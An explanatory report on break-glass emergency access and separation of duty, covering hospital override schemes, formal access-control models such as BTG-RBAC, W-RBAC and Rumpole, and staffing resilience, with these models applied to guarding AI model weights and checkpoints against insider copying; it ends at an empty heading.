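# Break-Glass Emergency Access and Separation of Duty, from Hospitals to AI Model Weights

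## What is break-glass access?

Break-glass access lets a person get access in an emergency that a system's normal rules would refuse. The person must take a deliberate step to get it, the system records that step, and a colleague reviews it later. A single use is called an override. The name comes from fire alarms with a glass cover that someone must break to raise the alarm (Brucker and Petritsch, *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, 2009). In hospitals, doctors on duty use overrides to open patient records they would not normally be allowed to see. Business-software companies sell break-glass features for corporate systems, and engineers who run large computer networks keep break-glass access for outages.

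Suppose a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, stops at 3 a.m. on a cluster of several thousand chips. The on-call engineer traces the fault to a storage server and knows the command that would clear it. Because the command is powerful, company rules require a second engineer to approve it, but the second engineer does not pick up the phone. The first engineer could leave the chips idle until morning, or use a colleague's password, if they know it, which would put the wrong name in the log. If the company has set up break-glass access, the engineer can instead declare an emergency, give a reason, run the command alone and answer for it the next day.

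NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards institute, advises organisations to consider the risk of a two-person rule where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. It also gives two examples of when an override may be necessary: a threat to human life, and an event that threatens an organisation's critical missions or business functions. A stalled training run probably endangers nobody, but it wastes money and time, so it falls under the second, looser example.

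The third course needs care on this cluster because of the data stored nearby. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. During training the cluster also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the training state used to restart an interrupted run, so a person repairing storage may be able to reach them. A thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place. The company can cancel a password or change a lock, but it can't retrieve a copy from somebody else's disk. NIST makes the general point that organisations "can only directly protect information when it resides within the system". Ten minutes of emergency access could therefore do permanent harm, even if everything done in that time was recorded.

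### Roles, permissions and the second person

Access control determines what each person may do in a system. The smallest unit is a permission, such as permission to restart one server or read one folder. Assigning permissions person by person becomes unmanageable in a large company. The usual solution is role-based access control (RBAC), which assigns permissions to roles and then gives people roles. For example, anyone with the role of storage engineer can restart storage servers, and loses that ability when they move to another team. The drawback is that a role may include permissions that a particular holder doesn't need.

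Standing access is permission that a person holds all the time. A storage engineer with standing access to every checkpoint can read them even while on holiday, and so can an intruder who steals the engineer's password. The term "insider" covers both the engineer and the intruder. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a 2020 book from Google, gives a sample classification of company data in which nobody has permanent access to the most sensitive class.

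Roles limit what a person can do, but they do not stop one person from completing a harmful task alone. Separation of duty is meant to prevent this by forbidding any one person from carrying out every step of a sensitive task. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, use the example of purchase orders. A clerk who can both create and approve an order can make up a false one and pocket the money. If different clerks handle the two steps, the fraud requires a conspiracy, which is easier to expose. They also cite an earlier version of the idea, the computer scientist R. Needham's 1973 remark that a lock with two keys survives any one accident, deception or betrayal.

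The static form of the rule forbids one person to hold two conflicting roles, so nobody who creates orders may ever become an approver. The dynamic form lets a person hold both roles but not use both in the same session or case. Under it, Ana may approve Ben's order on Monday and create her own on Tuesday, which Ben or somebody else must approve. Simon and Zurko consider the static form too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to act in both roles.

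Two-person approval applies separation of duty to a single action, which goes ahead only after a second authorised person agrees. This rule blocks the engineer at 3 a.m. It is a sound rule, but an honest engineer's reason for bypassing it (the run is down and nobody is answering) is also the reason a malicious insider would give.

### The parts of an override

Brucker and Petritsch describe break-glass as a quick way to extend a person's access rights in exceptional cases. Marinovic's thesis, *Rumpole*, describes a technique that lets users override a refusal if they agree to fulfil some obligations. An obligation is a condition of access, such as giving a reason or alerting a supervisor. Published definitions like these are too brief to tell an engineer what to build. The schemes that people have designed or run have seven parts between them, although a given scheme may lack one or two.

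Someone must decide in advance who may use the override. HealtheConnections' *Break the Glass Emergency Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), a guide for users of an American health-record exchange, restricts it to organisations that routinely manage medical emergencies. Barrett and colleagues would generally give it only to site reliability engineers, the team responsible for keeping a service running. A short list limits how many people could misuse the override, but makes it more likely that nobody on the list is available when it is needed.

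The user must then deliberately choose to override the refusal. *How to break access control in a controlled manner*, by Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, describes a scheme for a hospital in Porto. When the system refuses a doctor access, it shows a notice that they can go ahead by breaking the glass and that it will record what they do. The screen then freezes until the doctor either declines or agrees and picks a reason, so nobody who goes ahead can later claim they opened the record by mistake.

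Break-glass schemes differ widely in scope, meaning how much the override opens. The HealtheConnections override removes only the requirement for the patient's consent. In an example from Brucker and Petritsch, an emergency lets every user read any medical record, but only a record's owner can change or delete it. The mechanism that Barrett and colleagues have in mind bypasses the authorisation system completely. A narrow override might let the engineer on call run one repair command, while a broad one might give them control of the whole storage server, including any checkpoints on it.

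An override also needs a time limit. RIQI's *Temporary Emergency Access*, a guide for clinical staff in Rhode Island, gives the state's rule that emergency access may not extend beyond the emergency. The rule is sound, but it depends on someone noticing that the emergency has ended. For accounts that administrators open in a crisis, NIST prefers automatic closure after a set period "rather than at the convenience of the system administrator". The six-step Porto scheme does not include an expiry.

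The alert about the override goes to another person immediately. In Porto, the system automatically notifies the doctor's superior, so the hospital must keep an accurate list of who reports to whom. Ferreira and colleagues expected keeping the list accurate to be hard because hospital staff often change roles and departments. They also wondered what would happen if managers received so many notices that they stopped reading them.

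In the post-hoc review that follows, someone examines the override and decides whether it was justified or an intrusion. Someone must then restore the normal rules, a step that is easy to forget. The engineer's extra permissions must end, and if the override used a shared password, someone must change it because the last user still knows it. In the 3 a.m. case, a proper restoration would also fix the rota, which had one approver and no substitute.

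### Two forms with separate origins

The engineer in the example can still sign in, and only a rule blocks their access. The system can therefore override the rule for them and record everything they do under their own name. This kind of override would not work if the sign-in service itself had failed, because the system could not identify anyone to grant it to. Organisations prepare for that by keeping an emergency account, a powerful account reserved for when normal accounts or sign-in systems fail.

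The two forms grew out of different problems. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, started from cases where a working system refuses a user's request. In one example, a user with a deadline arrives early, finds that someone has changed the printer settings, and cannot find the administrator. Povey sorted actions into legitimate, dangerous and questionable ones. Questionable actions may be honest but need privileges the user does not normally have. An "optimistic" system allows and logs them, and the administrator reverses any that turn out to be improper. Povey developed the idea further the same year in "Optimistic Security". Bykova (2004), in *What Should a Good Security Model Be?*, lists the five requirements of optimistic security as constrained entry points, accountability, auditability, recoverability and deterrents, and includes emergency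 "break-glass" tools among its suitable uses.

Povey's recoverability requirement allows only actions that can be reversed, as when the administrator restores the old printer settings. Reading cannot be reversed, because no later step can make a person forget a document or take back a copied file. An action that exposes weights for copying therefore does not qualify for optimistic treatment under Povey's rules, however good the log. Povey also thought that in financial systems the risk of fraud outweighed the benefit of the approach.

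The reserve account has its own source, *Break-Glass* (2004), a white paper from three industry associations' Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee. It covers medical equipment and hospital information systems when the normal sign-in does not work or the operator cannot complete it. Brucker and Petritsch summarise the method in four steps. Administrators create the accounts in advance, when there is time to decide what each should be able to do. They give staff a way to get the login details when necessary, perhaps on a printed page or a smart card. They monitor use, and they clean up afterwards.

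An emergency account works when little else does, but it often carries nearly unlimited rights and is harder to trace to a person than an override by a known user. The log records that the account signed in, but identifying who used it requires a separate record of who took the card from the cabinet. NIST warns about this loss of accountability with shared accounts generally. NIST uses "emergency account" only for an account that administrators create during a crisis and soon disable, and calls the permanent reserve kind an account "of last resort". Brucker and Petritsch use "emergency account" for the reserve kind, as does this report.

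In 2006, Ferreira and colleagues cited both Povey and the white paper. Their system at the Hospital S. João, which more than 500 doctors used daily, took the first form, in which the system warns a named user, requires a reason and notifies a superior. Health professionals had asked for the override. It let them read records, which cannot be undone, so the justification shifted from Povey's to the argument that protecting a patient's health may justify a breach of confidentiality that someone examines afterwards. The paper is good evidence of how to design an override but almost no evidence of how people use one, because the hospital had not yet fully implemented the policy. The same justification does not automatically apply to an AI company that borrows the design, because a life rarely depends on repairing a training cluster.

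### Four borderline cases

Just-in-time access is temporary, like an override, but it is granted through the normal approval process and breaks no rule. For example, an engineer asks for an hour on a storage server, a manager agrees, and the permission expires when the hour is up. NIST similarly distinguishes temporary accounts, which administrators set up by the normal procedure, from emergency accounts, which may bypass it. Barrett and colleagues use the term more loosely, counting broad approval by a second person as a valuable breakglass mechanism when an unusual task has no workflow of its own. Under the stricter definition, that approval is not break-glass if it is all the ordinary rule requires.

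Delegation to a deputy is not break-glass access either. If the absent approver had named a substitute the day before, the engineer could have called the substitute, and two people would have agreed as usual. Good delegation makes overrides rarer. It fails when the deputy is the engineer making the request, because the same person then asks and approves. This removes the second check without any emergency, alert or review.

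A hidden vendor password, which a manufacturer builds into a machine and which works for anyone who knows it, will let an engineer in during an emergency, but it fails nearly every other part of the definition. The owner has not decided who may use it, its use may leave no distinct record, and no one reviews logins they don't know are possible. Ferreira and colleagues describe a similar situation with paper records, in which hospital staff could walk into the medical records room and read anything there, and faced consequences only if someone saw them and became suspicious. A vendor password can become a proper emergency account if the owner learns of it, replaces it, locks the new one away and sets an alarm on its use.

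The hardest case is the override that people use every day. Each use may follow the procedure, with a named user, a reason, an alert and a reviewer's signature, even though there is no emergency. If engineers must break the glass to do routine work, the ordinary rules are wrong, and the people authorized to use the override effectively have standing access with extra steps. Barrett and colleagues describe how this happens when reviewers approve uses without scrutiny, and they treat repeated use for the same task as a sign that the task needs a safer, ordinary tool. Until someone builds that tool, an insider's misuse of the override will be hard to distinguish from routine use in the log.

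## How does an access control system permit an override?

An access control system uses a decision engine to respond to each request. In standard role-based access control, the engine checks whether any role active in the person's current session has permission for the requested operation on the requested object, such as reading a particular file. It returns "grant" if one does and "deny" otherwise. An engine with only these two responses cannot offer an override, so organisations that want one often keep emergency accounts outside the normal rules. The alternative is to build the override into the engine's decision.

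### A third answer

In *How to securely break into RBAC* (2009), Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues present BTG-RBAC, a model that adds a third answer, "break the glass", to the usual "grant" and "deny". It means that the rules refuse the request but the person may override the refusal. They describe introducing the model at a healthcare institution in Portugal, where the law restricts genetic information to a limited group of professionals.

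*Modelling Access Control for Healthcare Information Systems* (Ferreira, 2010) gives the full override procedure and a prototype that protects confidential student records. Professors may read the records, lecturers may read them only by breaking the glass, and students may not read them at all.

When Rui signs in and asks for a confidential record, the application passes the request to the engine. The engine finds no rule that lets lecturers read the record outright, but it finds one that lets them break the glass, so it returns the third answer. For the same request, David would get "grant", and Ana would get "deny" with no offer of an override.

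The application then warns Rui that the record is normally off limits and asks whether to go ahead. If Rui declines, the request ends. If Rui agrees, and gives a reason if the policy requires one, the application sends the engine a second request, for permission to break the glass. The engine checks that lecturers have that permission, marks the glass as broken, and returns "grant" with a list of obligations. In the prototype, these include an email to the person responsible for the records. The application carries out the obligations and offers Rui the record again. When Rui clicks on it, the application repeats the original request, which the engine now grants because the glass is broken.

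The engine only lists the obligations, and the application has to carry them out. If a programming error in the application skips the email, Rui still gets the record and nobody learns of the override. Testing therefore has to cover the application as well as the rules.

Because breaking the glass and reading the record are separate requests, different people can make them. Von Stackelberg, Böhm and Bracht (2011), in *Embedding 'Break the Glass' into Business Process Models*, distinguish the person who breaks the glass, the person who then gets access and the person who fulfils the obligations. In their medical example, a patient could break the glass for a physician. They also let a designer require a second person to agree to an override, although overriding a rule that already requires two people raises further problems.

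Some obligations are due immediately and others much later. Von Stackelberg and colleagues give the example of a Dutch scheme in which an assessor approves a job seeker's CV before it goes to employers. A candidate in a hurry may break the glass and send the unapproved version. The system must then inform the assessor and send the CV again once the assessor has approved it. The approved CV repairs some of the damage, but the employer has already read the unapproved one.

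After an override, the glass must be reset from broken to whole, and Ferreira provides three ways to do this. The engine can reset it after a specified event, such as 30 minutes passing or a certain number of accesses. A separate program can send the engine a reset command, perhaps as one of the obligations. Or, as in the prototype, a person with the right permission can reset it by hand, and the glass stays broken until they do.

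### The glass that stays broken

While the glass is broken, people other than the one who broke it can also use the emergency access. In Ferreira's model, the engine stores a true-or-false variable for each glass, and the policy's author decides what the variable covers. It can apply to a role, operation, object or period, or any combination of these, but Ferreira's list does not include the individual user. One of Ferreira's sample variables covers every role and every operation on an object for a whole day. If anyone breaks that glass, it is broken for every role that has a break-glass permission on the object.

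Ferreira wanted this flexibility and compared it to the glass on a hotel fire door. The comparison works well for an evacuation, where everyone should be able to leave once one guest has opened the door, but less well for confidential records. In *Comparing and Integrating Break-the-Glass and Delegation* (2016), Ferreira and Lenzini pointed out that users in the same role can go through the broken glass without any obligations until someone resets it, which they wrote "seems to invite for abuses".

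Suppose Rui breaks the glass at 10:00 and it resets after 30 minutes. At 10:10 another lecturer opens the same record. This lecturer sees no warning, gives no reason and triggers no email, and the earlier email names only Rui. An insider could exploit this by waiting for a colleague's emergency. On a computing cluster the timing might not be hard, since the whole team usually knows when something is down.

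A careful administrator can reduce the problem within the original model. One of Ferreira's sample policies has a role whose members cannot break the glass but may read the object once somebody else has, and each of their reads is recorded in the audit log. Applying the same logging obligation to every role would at least leave a record of everyone who read the object after Rui broke the glass. The prototype was also narrower than the model required, because its database stored the variable separately for each user. These precautions are optional, though, and an administrator who forgets them gets weaker protection.

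Ferreira and Lenzini remove the stored variable altogether. Let *u* be a user and *p* a permission, such as reading a blood test. BTG(*p*) is the permission to break the glass on *p*, and *a* is the user's answer when the system offers an override. The policy set π lists which users hold which permissions through their active roles. The authorisation function is then:

```
Auth′(u, p, a) =
    true                  if (u, p) ∈ π
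    false                 if (u, p) ∉ π and a = no
    (u, BTG(p)) ∈ π       if (u, p) ∉ π and a = yes
```

Under this formula, a user who holds the permission gets access. A user who does not hold it is refused unless they accept the override and π contains the matching break-glass permission. To keep the notation short, the formula leaves out obligations, which Ferreira and Lenzini assume a designer can add back.

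Their example concerns Rachel, whose blood test has come back positive for HIV. Rachel's doctor, Dr. John, is travelling and out of reach. Dr. Mario sometimes substitutes for Dr. John, and Dr. John's assistant, Michel, can put patients in touch with Dr. Mario. The policy set has two entries:

```
π = { (Dr. John,  read(blood test)),
      (Dr. Mario, BTG(read(blood test))) }
```

Dr. John's request matches the first line of the function, which returns true. Dr. Mario does not have the reading permission. If Dr. Mario declines the override, the second line returns false. If Dr. Mario accepts it, the third line finds Dr. Mario's break-glass permission in π and returns true. Michel has no entry at all, so the function returns false even if Michel accepts the override.

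Dr. Mario's override does not change π. If Dr. Mario or another doctor in the same role asks for the blood test a minute later, that doctor must also answer yes and take on the obligations, because the system keeps no record of earlier overrides.

The drawback is that an engineer whose repair takes forty protected steps would have to accept forty warnings, and would probably stop reading them long before the end. A compromise would be to keep a short time window but limit it to one named person and one object. This would spare the engineer most of the prompts and still keep colleagues out.

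With per-request overrides, Dr. Mario's permission is in π from the start, so Dr. Mario could read the blood test while Dr. John is in the next room, with only the record of the override as a deterrent. Ferreira and Lenzini therefore combine break-glass with delegation. Before leaving, Dr. John gives Michel a break-glass permission to transfer the right to read the blood test. When Rachel calls, Michel breaks the glass and transfers that right to Dr. Mario, and can take it back afterwards. Michel never gains the right to read the test, and Dr. Mario cannot read it until Michel acts. This protects the test better than an override that Dr. Mario confirms alone, but it fails if Michel is away too.

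### What decides that an override may go ahead?

In both BTG-RBAC and Ferreira and Lenzini's function, an override needs a rule written in advance and the user's consent, but neither tests whether there is an emergency. Dr. Mario could answer yes out of curiosity, and the function would still return true. Other designers have moved the decision elsewhere.

Brucker and Petritsch arrange emergency policies in layers above the regular one. A policy *p* refines a policy *p*′, written *p* ⊑ *p*′, if *p*′ also allows every sequence of actions that *p* allows, which makes *p* at least as strict. An emergency level is any policy, other than the regular one, that the regular policy refines. Their medical-records example has a low and a high emergency level. The regular policy is always active, and a separate policy determines who may switch the emergency levels on and off.

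When a user requests access, the engine checks the active policies from strictest to loosest and applies the first one that allows the request. The user therefore gets access under the level that departs least from the regular policy, with that level's obligations. If two levels are equally close to the regular policy but carry different obligations, the order the programmer put them in determines which obligations apply. A company using this design should check for such ties beforehand, since one level might require an alert to a manager and the other only a log entry.

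Here, whoever may activate a level makes the decision. That person may know that there is a real emergency, but the system does not check. Once active, a level is open to everyone it covers, much like the broken glass in BTG-RBAC. Unlike in BTG-RBAC, its obligations apply every time it grants access, so a colleague who uses a level that someone else activated incurs them too. A system can also ask each user to confirm before an override.

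Keeping overrides in the rules also lets a designer check them before anyone uses them. Tasali, Sublett and Vasserman (2020), in *Controlled BTG*, object that medical systems have mostly treated break-glass as all or nothing. They layer a policy that permits specific overrides on top of the existing rules, and they formally verified that a sample set of combined policies preserved the original aims while allowing the extra access. Logical Hacking's *Generic Break Glass*, the project page for Brucker and Petritsch's approach, offers free software that adds break-glass to several existing access control models. With either approach, a person must still judge whether the emergency is real.

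Crampton and Morisset (2011), in *An Auto-Delegation Mechanism for Access Control Systems*, propose an override for systems where the people available change unpredictably and there may be nobody to delegate a permission by hand. As Ferreira and Lenzini describe the rule, a user may delegate a permission to themselves only when nobody who legitimately holds it is present in the system. The computer can check this without relying on what the user claims.

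But the absence of an approver is a poor measure of emergency. Normally no approver is signed in at 3 a.m., and an insider can wait until then. The test also counts an approver who fell asleep without signing out as present, so an engineer with a real outage cannot get an override. Ferreira and Lenzini also object that a doctor might let a trusted assistant self-delegate routinely, whereas breaking the glass always marks an exception. If a system uses the same mechanism for both, its log no longer distinguishes them.

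Of these designs, Marinovic's Rumpole comes closest to testing for a real emergency. Its policies can distinguish between knowing that an emergency exists, not knowing, and having conflicting evidence. According to Marinovic, other break-glass languages treat missing evidence as proof that there is no emergency. That assumption is risky because the fault that caused the emergency may also have disabled the sensors that would report it.

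Suppose an engineer reports that a storage server has failed. If the monitoring system shows the same failure, a Rumpole policy could allow the override with ordinary logging. If the monitoring system is down, the policy could still allow the override but require a second person to take part. If monitoring shows a healthy server, the evidence conflicts, and the policy could impose stricter obligations or refuse the override. A Rumpole policy can also specify what happens when a user fails to meet an obligation, such as when the engineer promises to file a report and then does not.

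Rumpole's decisions are only as reliable as the evidence they use. For example, a storage engineer may be able to crash the server, and the monitoring system would then correctly report a failure. Rumpole would therefore help much less against someone who can cause an emergency than against someone who falsely claims one. Marinovic demonstrated Rumpole by writing a policy for the override provisions of the US health-privacy rules. This shows that the language can express real requirements, but not how often the policy would produce the right decision in a real emergency.

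### Limits that no override can cross

A designer can limit what an emergency override permits even if the system cannot reliably recognise a false emergency. In BTG-RBAC, users can override a denial only where a rule allows it, so an action without such a rule stays blocked until an administrator adds one. In Brucker and Petritsch's scheme, the loosest possible emergency level allows every action, so the limits depend on which levels an organisation defines and lets people activate.

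*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) puts the limit in a separate layer. A machine-learning model proposes an answer to each request, but a small fixed program, the shield, makes the final decision. The shield first checks whether the request belongs to a "hard-deny" set and, if so, refuses or escalates it, whatever the model proposed. Only requests outside the set can reach the break-glass rules. The fixed check would also work without a learned model, placed in front of any of the override schemes above.

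Sarghaleh and Hazrati tested the arrangement on a 15-rule policy of their own. They tried 5,578 kinds of hard-deny request with each of the five answers the model could propose, and none of the 27,890 combinations produced access. In a sample of 8,000 requests, no override fell within the hard-deny set. In a further test, the system flagged all 244 overrides for audit. These results confirm that the program works as designed, but they state that an invented policy provides no evidence about real ones.

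Their work on real policies suggests that writing the hard-deny set is the difficult part. Two of the five public policies they examined contain explicit restrictions, of the form "only this department may do that". One of the authors and three language models each translated these restrictions into hard-deny rules. Between 50% and 70% of the rules blocked at least one request that the full policy allowed. One rule barred everyone outside sales departments from searching, sending or viewing invoices. It covered 61,932 possible requests, 6,489 of which the full policy allowed.

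The translators had mostly read the sentences correctly. The rules went wrong because a restriction in one section of a policy applied only to that section, while elsewhere the policy granted the same access to other people. Without checking, the four sets of rules would have blocked between 16% and 78% of everything the policies allowed. Sarghaleh and Hazrati compared each rule with every possible request, up to 794,250, and kept only the rules that blocked nothing legitimate. An organisation that wants absolute limits should check them this way before an emergency, because an engineer blocked by a mistaken limit can't override it.

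A hard limit can also fail open. The shield identifies a forbidden request by its attributes, such as the type of file or the user's department. When Sarghaleh and Hazrati removed some attributes from requests to their invented policy, the shield failed to block about 60% of the requests it should have stopped. A rule against copying checkpoints off a cluster would have the same weakness if it relied on labels, because it would not stop anyone from copying an unlabelled checkpoint.

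## What happens to separation of duty during an override?

An override that opens one more patient record to a doctor leaves the hospital's other checks in place, but one that suspends a two-person rule removes another person's check from the task. BTG-RBAC does not cover this second case, because it attaches overrides to single permissions and has no rules that connect two tasks. *Model-driven specification and enforcement of RBAC break-glass policies* (Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck, 2014) adds overrides to a model that has such rules. The model describes processes, which are planned sequences of tasks, and treats each run, such as one patient's visit, as a separate instance.

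### One physician plans, another confirms

The main example is a medical examination with four tasks. A physician examines the patient and then decides on a treatment. A second physician confirms the plan, and treatment begins only after that. Junior physicians may do every task except the confirmation, which requires a senior physician. A senior physician may be authorized to both plan and confirm treatments but may not do both for the same visit, so the rule is a dynamic exclusion.

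Three kinds of emergency would delay the treatment. There may be no senior physician on duty. The only physician on duty may be a senior physician who made the plan and therefore cannot confirm it. Or the plan may not meet one of the hospital's conditions for confirmation, even though the physician thinks it is right for this patient.

The model handles all three with the same procedure. The physician explicitly chooses to override. The system checks that the physician holds the confirming task, either through a normal role or through a special break-glass permission. It then records who took the task and in which role, marks the confirmation as "broken", and starts a review. One broken task makes the whole instance broken.

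The check in this procedure works differently for the two forms of separation of duty. Under a static exclusion, nobody may be assigned both tasks, so a person assigned one fails the check for the other. An override is possible only if an administrator has written an explicit break-glass permission for a role or a named person. Under a dynamic exclusion, a person may be assigned both tasks but may not perform both in the same instance. Someone assigned both passes the check without extra permission, and the override lifts the exclusion.

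Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck justify the difference on the grounds that a senior who holds both tasks is qualified for both. This argument is reasonable where the second physician is there mainly to catch mistakes, but weaker against an insider, whose competence is not the problem. The dynamic form is also harder to audit. An administrator can find everyone able to override a static exclusion by searching for break-glass permissions. Under a dynamic exclusion, the same search may find nobody, even though everyone who holds both tasks can override it.

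An override can also lift more rules than the emergency requires. In the formal definitions, a task performed under an override no longer has to satisfy any of its exclusions or conditions. Suppose the hospital gives junior physicians a break-glass permission to confirm treatments when no senior is on duty, expecting one junior to check another's plan. The same permission lets a junior confirm their own plan, even when a colleague is available to check it. Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck show how to narrow overrides with Rumpole, the policy language whose policies can depend on evidence of an emergency. One of their sample rules limits an override to night shifts, and another lifts the two-person rule only if the physician agrees to give a reason. A hospital could add a rule that lets physicians confirm their own plans only when no other physician is available.

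### Who reviews the override?

The basic model does not test for an emergency. Anyone with a break-glass privilege may use it whenever they see fit. Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck argue that two features prevent abuse: nobody can override by accident, and every broken instance gets a review. The first does nothing to stop a person who means to misuse the override, so the protection depends on the review and on whether the prospect of one deters people. The formal rule is:

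```
for every p in pi(T) with broken(p) = true,
there exists an r in review(T)
```

Here *T* is a type of process (such as the medical examination), pi(*T*) is the set of its instances, and review(*T*) is the review process the designer attached to it. The rule requires a review process to exist, and the override procedure starts one immediately. Neither sets a deadline for the review or requires anyone to finish it.

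The formal rules also do not require an independent reviewer, although the examples include one. In the hospital example, a physician who took no part in the examination reviews the override. In another, from an Austrian school, an external auditor checks the record of an evacuation. The dynamic exclusion cannot enforce this independence, because it applies within a single instance and the review is a separate process. A senior physician who planned and confirmed a treatment alone at night could review it in the morning without breaking any of the model's rules.

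A designer could close the gap by making confirmation and review statically exclusive, since static exclusions apply across all instances. Nobody who ever confirms treatments could then review one, so the hospital would need separate reviewing staff. Simon and Zurko describe a similar gap in Clark and Wilson's 1987 security policy, which barred the person who certifies a procedure from running it but did not record who the certifier was. The security administrator had to remember the rule and enforce it by hand.

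The practical evidence for the hospital model is about how readable its diagrams are. Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck redrew emergency processes from a collection of about 30 at a large Austrian school centre, then interviewed the headmaster, a teacher and an administrator for 20 to 25 minutes each. All three found the diagrams easy to understand, but the interviews did not test how staff would use an override. In the school's evacuation process, the headmaster normally activates the alarm, but any teacher or pupil may do so in a real emergency. This is a good use of an override because a false alarm is obvious to everybody and does little lasting harm.

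### Requesting and approving a checkpoint copy

Suppose an AI company applies the same model to copying checkpoints. Its storage engineers approve one another's requests, so they all hold both the request and approval tasks, and a dynamic exclusion prevents anyone from approving their own request. At 3 a.m. Lena wants to copy a checkpoint off a failing server, and none of the other engineers answers the phone. Under the model, Lena can take over the approval by override. She has this power because she holds the ordinary approval task, although the company never decided to give it to her.

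If a separate security team handles approvals, the exclusion is static. Lena does not hold the approval task and cannot take it unless an administrator has written a break-glass permission, which the company can refuse to create. Simon and Zurko considered the static form too rigid for most organisations, but the rigidity is useful when the task is copying weights.

The hospital's case for an override is also stronger than Lena's. Delay may harm the patient, and a reviewer who finds a mistake in the plan may still be able to change the treatment. If Lena waits and the server fails, the company loses the training done since the last checkpoint it stored elsewhere. But if she is a malicious insider and copies the weights without waiting, nobody can get the copy back once the reviewer finds out.

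Other duties are safer to combine for an hour. If Lena both requests and approves a server restart, a colleague can review it in the morning, and a bad decision will probably just waste some computing time. The same is true of most configuration changes that a colleague can reverse, but not of a change that opens a network route out of the cluster, because a copy of the weights made through that route will still exist after the colleague closes it.

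The requester and the reviewer of an override should never be the same person, even temporarily, because then no second person would ever look at it. An emergency can justify skipping an approval that would come too late, but the review can wait until someone else is available.

The person using an override also must not control its log, since anyone who can delete the entries can hide what they did. This separation is easy to lose by accident, because full disks are a common cause of outages and deleting old logs is an obvious way to free space. The system should therefore send its records to a machine on which the on-call engineer has no administrative rights. A NIST control, reproduced in Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, requires two people to approve moving or deleting chosen audit information. The emergency override should not be able to suspend that control.

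### Ranking the rules

A company can give somebody else the power to suspend rules, instead of letting Lena do it alone, and limit which rules that person can suspend. *W-RBAC A Workflow Security Model Incorporating Controlled Overriding of Constraints* (Wainer, Barthelmess and Kumar, 2003) gives each rule a number for its importance. A role may hold the privilege override(*n*), which covers rules ranked *n* or lower. Nobody can override a rule that ranks above everybody's privilege.

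When the system finds nobody eligible for a task, a person responsible for the process can force an assignment, somewhat like the supervisor override in industrial standards. The person who receives the task must already have permission to do it, so the override can lift constraints such as separation of duty but cannot grant new permissions. The system refuses the assignment if it would break any rule ranked above the assigner's privilege.

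A company could write two rules for its cluster in W-RBAC's notation:

```
⊥ ← doer(u, request-restart, c), doer(u, approve-restart, c)   priority 3
⊥ ← doer(u, request-copy, c),    doer(u, approve-copy, c)      priority 9
```

The symbol ⊥ means a contradiction, and doer(*u*, *t*, *c*) means that person *u* did task *t* in case *c*. Each line forbids one person from both making and approving the same request. If the incident lead holds override(5), the lead can assign Lena to approve her own restart but not her own checkpoint copy. The command does not require the assigner and the recipient to be different people, so a lead who can approve restarts could assign the approval to themselves. The company would need a separate rule to forbid that.

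The ranks can let someone review a restart that they approved through an override. W-RBAC stores each forced assignment with the rank of the rule it broke, and afterwards ignores that assignment when checking rules of the same or lower rank, so that one exception doesn't make the whole database contradictory. Suppose a rule of rank 2 bars whoever approved a restart from reviewing it. Lena's forced approval has rank 3, so the system ignores it when checking that rule. Unless another rule excludes Lena as the requester, Lena could review the restart without another override. A rule about reviewers therefore needs a higher rank than any rule that somebody can override.

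W-RBAC can also apply rules across separate cases, which the hospital model's dynamic exclusion cannot. In an example from Wainer and colleagues, if Amanda approves Beth's travel claim, Beth may not then approve Amanda's. A similar rule for reviews would stop two engineers from clearing each other's overrides.

Wainer and colleagues acknowledge that a single scale of importance is limiting. A hospital might want its chief medical officer to override important medical rules and its chief accounting officer to override important accounting rules, with neither able to override the other's. A single scale does not allow this. On a cluster, anyone privileged enough to suspend an important production rule could also suspend any lower-ranked rule about model weights. Their proof-of-concept program does not show whether administrators would rank real rules sensibly.

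Some emergencies seem to need an override because of how an earlier task was assigned. W-RBAC, like most workflow systems, assigns each task only when it comes up, and an unlucky choice can leave nobody eligible for a later task. Suppose Omar is the only approver awake and files the request for a copy himself. No one can then approve it. If Lena had filed the request, Omar could have approved it.

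### Keeping enough people available

Li, Tripunitara and Wang show how to check for staff shortages in advance in *Resiliency Policies in Access Control*. They write a resiliency policy as rp⟨*P*, *s*, *d*, *t*⟩, where *P* is the set of permissions that a task needs. The policy holds if, when any *s* people are absent, the others can still form *d* separate teams of at most *t* people whose members together hold every permission in *P*.

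In the paper's example, an office of five people releases funds. Somebody must endorse the request, somebody must issue the cheque and somebody must log it. Only Alice, Bob and Carl can endorse. With any one person absent, the office can still form two complete teams. With any two absent, it can still form at least one, but it cannot form a second if Alice and Bob are both away. If Alice, Bob and Carl are all away, the office cannot release funds because nobody can endorse the request.

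A company that needs only one team, of any size, can check its resilience by counting whether every permission has more than *s* holders. The general problem is computationally hard, but Li and colleagues wrote a program that handles fairly large cases. In a test with 100 users and eight absences, it reduced about 190 billion combinations of absent people to about 9,000. *Resiliency Policies in Access Control Revisited* connects these problems with workflow satisfiability, which is whether a company can staff every step of a process without breaking a rule. Omar's request is a small example of a process that becomes impossible to staff.

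Resilience and separation of duty conflict. If everyone has every permission, absences matter little, but one person can do the whole task. Li and colleagues therefore combine the two requirements in one policy, under which a task must need at least *k* people and must survive any *s* absences. If the task uses *n* permissions, they prove that the number of staff, *m*, must satisfy both of these conditions:

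```
m ≥ k + s
m ≥ (s + 1)n / (n − k + 1), rounded up
```

Copying a checkpoint uses two permissions, to request and to approve, and should need two people. With *n* = 2 and *k* = 2, the second condition becomes *m* ≥ 2(*s* + 1). The company therefore needs four people to cover one absence and six to cover two, with half of them requesters and half approvers. If everyone may hold both permissions and a dynamic exclusion stops anyone from using both on the same request, *s* + 2 people are enough, which means three for one absence and four for two. The static form needs one more person than the dynamic form to cover one absence and two more to cover two. In return, nobody can take over an approval unless an administrator has given them permission to approve.

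### How many approvers?

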